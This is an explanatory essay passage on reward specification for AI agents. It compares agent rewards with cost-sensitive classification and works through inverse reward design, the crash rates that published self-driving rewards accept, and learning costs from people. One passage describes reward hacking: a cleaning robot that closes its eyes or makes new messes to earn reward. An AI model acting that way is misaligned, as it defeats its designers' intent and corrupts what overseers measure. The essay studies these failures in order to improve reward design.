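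One remedy is to penalise any change to the surroundings by default, which covers effects the designer forgot. Amodei and colleagues found problems with every version they considered. A robot that loses points whenever the room differs from its starting state has a reason to stop people from moving things. It is better to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Penalising the robot's power to affect its surroundings could lead it to break the vase straight away, so that it no longer has the power to break it later. Someone also has to set the size of the penalty, which means deciding how much disruption is acceptable in exchange for a clean office.

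### Costs that the designer does not know

Treating the costs as uncertain, as Russell suggests a machine should, does not by itself change the best decision. Person C from the bowel screening programme has a 12% risk of cancer. If a missed cancer is either 2 or 18 times as bad as a needless colonoscopy, with equal probability, sending C home has an expected cost of 0.24 or 2.16, which averages 1.20. Referral has an expected cost of 0.88 either way. The programme should therefore refer C, as it should if it knew the ratio was 10.

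The uncertainty matters if the machine can ask an official for the ratio. If the official would say "2", the programme could send C home at an expected cost of 0.24, and if the official would say "18", it would refer C at an expected cost of 0.88. The average is 0.56, compared with 0.88 for referring C without asking, so the answer is worth up to 0.32 of a needless colonoscopy. For Person A, who has a 60% risk, the answer is worth nothing because referral has the lower expected cost at either ratio. This is like Chow's option of passing a doubtful character to a clerk, except that the machine asks about the cost of a mistake instead of the correct answer.

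A more cautious setting would also change who is referred. If the programme always used the worse ratio, 18, it would refer people with a risk above about 5% instead of 9%.

Both approaches require the machine to identify which of its costs are doubtful, because a robot that treated them all as equally doubtful would never stop asking questions.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley, proposes that a machine should treat the reward someone wrote down as evidence about the reward they intended, given the situations they had in mind when they wrote it.

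In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass, so her reward does not cover lava, which the robot later encounters.

The method assumes that people tend to write rewards that work well in the places they are designing for. The probability that Alice writes a particular reward is proportional to

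e^(β × V)

where V is how well the robot would do in her test maps if it followed that reward, judged by what she really wants. The setting β says how good she is at writing rewards.

Here is a small version with made-up numbers. Alice's test map has a route over six squares of dirt, which cost 1 each, and a shortcut over four squares of grass. She can write a reward that sends the robot along the dirt or one that sends it across the grass, and she writes the first. With β = 1, these are the chances that she would have done so under four possible sets of true costs:

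| True cost of grass | True cost of lava | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance she writes the dirt reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −6 | −12 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 8 | −6 | −12 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0 | −6 | −4 | 12% |
| 1 | 8 | −6 | −4 | 12% |

If all four were equally likely beforehand, the robot should now assign an 89% probability to the penalty for grass being 3. Alice's test map had no lava, so the penalty for lava is still as likely to be 8 as 0. The robot can therefore trust what she wrote about grass but doubt what her reward implies about lava.

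The robot must choose between a short route, with four squares of dirt and one of lava, and a long one with nine squares of dirt. Taken literally, Alice's reward gives costs of 4 and 9, so the robot crosses the lava. Averaging over the two possible costs of lava gives 8 and 9, so it still crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average reward ignores the uncertainty their method found. They had the robot plan for the worst plausible reward instead, which gives costs of 12 and 9, so it takes the long route. This is Wald's minimax rule, applied to uncertainty about what people want instead of uncertainty about the state of the world.

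They tested the method on simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. In the simplest version, where the robot could sense lava as a separate kind of ground, it reliably avoided lava that a robot following its reward function literally would cross. In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings had always matched in training. On lava, one sensor gave the reading for the target and the other gave the reading for grass. The robot headed for the real target, where both readings matched.

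A harder version described each square with 50 raw measurements, none of which stood for lava. The method still helped, but it worked much less well when Alice's reward depended on a classifier whose only labels were "dirt", "grass" and "target", and which therefore mislabelled lava, sometimes as "target".

Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid every unfamiliar thing, even a giant pot of gold. This is close to Jeffrey's complaint that minimax is extremely pessimistic. The robot's plan also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. A shift that would change no decision in Elkan's theory can change the robot's route, so the researchers had to choose a reference point. Comparing each route with what the robot would have met in training worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

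The experiments also provide little evidence about real designers. The researchers supplied Alice's rewards themselves, and their model assumes that her mistakes are random, whereas people who forget lava once may forget it every time. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addresses this problem with a system that proposes new environments to the designer, who writes a reward for each. The system chooses environments that help to reveal the intended reward, so Alice might see a map with lava before the robot encounters any.

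### The crash rate that a reward accepts

Many published reward functions imply a cost ratio that their designers may never have calculated. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. Nine of the reward functions could be used to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher, although one of the seven came from a racing video game.

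One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator that many of the other papers also used. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, equal to the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway scores 501 and a parked car scores 0. The crashed car misses the points for the second half of the trip, but a car that crashes just before the destination loses almost no points.

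The other two rewards preferred parking to a certain crash, so Knox and colleagues worked out how much risk they would accept. One, from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections, deducts 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a crash, and gives 1 point for reaching the other side. If a crossing takes four seconds, success is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway is worth −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit is worth −1. With a probability p of crossing safely, driving beats waiting when

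0.8p − 10.1 × (1 − p) > −1

which gives p > 9.1 / 10.9, or 0.835. This is the threshold formula from cancer screening. Compared with waiting, a crash costs 9.1 and a missed chance to cross costs 1.8, a ratio of about 5. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes in almost one attempt in six.

| | Intersection reward | LeTS-Drive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trip | 0.8 | −31 |
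| Stay put | −1 | −120 |
| Crash halfway | −10.1 | −2,342 |
| Crashes accepted | 1 in 6 attempts | 1 in 26 attempts |
| Distance per crash | 0.11 km | 1.02 km |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but their other figures follow from −2,342.)

LeTS-Drive, a system for driving among crowds, had the strictest reward of the nine. Under that reward, a car could still score as acceptable while crashing at 2,000 times the rate per kilometre that Knox and colleagues roughly estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The intersection reward allows about 18,000 times that estimated rate. To bring it down to the teenagers' rate, the crash penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10.

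The comparison by distance makes the car look worse than it should, because the car covers only 20 metres, all of them at a junction. Even so, crashing at one junction in six is far too high a rate for a taxi.

The accepted rate also depends on settings that seem to have nothing to do with safety. In the intersection paper, the car had 60 seconds instead of 20 when something blocked its view. Waiting then loses the car 3 points, and if nothing else changes, the accepted rate is about one crash in three attempts. The designers presumably wanted to give the car more time, not to raise the accepted crash rate.

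One practical reason to keep the penalty small is that a car crashes constantly early in training, and a large penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove well enough. The rewards therefore probably reflect what made training work and are poor evidence of how bad anyone thought a crash was. The accepted crash rate is also not the rate at which the trained cars crashed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for checking driving rewards, only a manual method with eight checks, and judged one of those checks impractical in a setting as complex as driving.

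### Where the comparison with error costs breaks down

Cost-sensitive learning relies on conditions that an agent, a program that takes a series of actions, does not meet. An agent's reward is therefore not just a cost matrix with a few more entries, although the driving example makes it look like one.

All of a classifier's possible errors can be listed, even if the list is long. The mistake that Google Photos made in 2015 was on such a list, probably with the wrong cost, but knocking over the vase was not on any list.

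A classifier's prediction also does not affect the true answer, such as whether someone has cancer. In a cost matrix whose rows are predictions and whose columns are true answers, the classifier therefore determines only the row. An agent can influence the column too. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot that might close its eyes if it were rewarded for seeing no mess, or make new messes if it were rewarded for cleaning them up. This is called reward hacking, and a better cost ratio would not prevent it, because the robot is changing which outcomes occur or which ones are recorded.

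Adding up costs also works well when the cases are separate patients, but not when they are steps in one journey. Knox and colleagues consider a reward proportional to the share of the route a car has covered. Under this reward, a taxi service that always drops people halfway would get the same total reward as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

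Some systems that only make predictions also break these rules, as Facebook's feed did when political parties changed their posts to suit it. A system breaks them when its output affects the things that later determine its score, and agents are the clearest case.

Better technology also makes a bad cost matrix less important but a bad reward more important. A classifier that is never wrong incurs none of the costs in its matrix, whereas a more capable agent is better at finding whatever the reward left out. Imagine that a cleaning robot divides ten hours a week between cleaning, which its reward counts, and keeping out of people's way, which it does not, and suppose the benefit to the office is the product of the two numbers. Going from 2 hours of cleaning to 5 raises the benefit from 16 to 25, so the reward would look well designed if the robot could not clean for longer than that. But the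 benefit falls to 9 at 9 hours of cleaning and to zero at 10.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes such gaps as features that seem irrelevant to the designer but turn out to matter. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the gap mathematically. The agent does not know the true reward, which is too complex to write down exactly, and pursues an approximation of it.

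### Whether one field grew out of the other

The founding papers on the specification problem don't cite work on cost-sensitive learning, which suggests that the problem did not grow out of that field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists 170 references, and none of their titles concerns cost-sensitive learning. It cites Charles Elkan, but for a survey on privacy that he co-authored, and Jerzy Neyman for a 1923 paper on agricultural experiments. Many of the references are on reinforcement learning and causal inference. The paper also cites several econometricians and the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, but it does not cite Wiener.

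*Inverse Reward Design* does not cite Wiener or cost-sensitive learning either. It builds on research into inferring people's goals from their behaviour, and on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how listeners work out what a speaker means. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all are, since the speaker could easily have said "all". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues read Alice's reward in a similar way. Knox and colleagues took their test of acceptable risk from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

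Missing citations in three papers are weak evidence about influence, because ideas also travel through textbooks and lectures. But they fit the view that cost-sensitive learning and research on the specification problem developed separately from a common source. A reward is Wald's loss with the sign reversed, and methods in both fields choose actions by their expected value. Cost-sensitive learning is better described as an early special case of the specification problem than as its origin. Researchers have since begun to connect the two fields, and in 2025 Autor and colleagues called weighting errors by their costs a standard alignment practice.

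### Learning the costs from people

Designers might let a machine learn costs from people's choices, as the reward models behind chatbots do, instead of writing down a number for every outcome. This also catches some omissions, since a person who watches a robot smash a vase can object without having thought of vases beforehand.

Learning a reward function does not remove the designer's judgement. Knox and colleagues note that many such methods learn only the weights on a list of features that someone has already chosen, so they cannot give weight to a vase that is not on the list. Neural networks may not need the list, but checking what they have learned is hard, because there is no agreed true reward to compare it with. Knox and colleagues consider blind trust in a learned reward unacceptable for driving.

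Someone also has to decide whose choices count. In both *Inverse Reward Design* and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the intended reward is the designer's. But a self-driving car also affects passengers, cyclists, pedestrians, residents and other drivers. Knox and colleagues expect the right weights to differ between regions and even between trips by the same car. They found no research on measuring how well a reward serves all these people.

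One suggestion is to express every error cost in money, as governments already do for some risks. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death was worth $116 per person. People can at least challenge a published figure like this. But if the other values come from what people are willing to pay, rich people's convenience will count for more than poor people's.

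Designers who ask people directly still have to decide how to combine their answers. Suppose five people say how many needless emergency stops are as bad as one collision, and their answers are 5, 10, 10, 50 and 1,000. The median is 10 and the mean is 215. A car that used the median would brake when the risk of a collision reached 9%, and one that used the mean would brake at 0.5%. Converting each answer to a braking threshold before averaging gives a ratio of about 12.5.

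As with the astronomer's five readings, one extreme answer moves the mean a long way but does not change the median. A car that used the median would therefore ignore how strongly the fifth person felt, even if that person was the only cyclist in the group.
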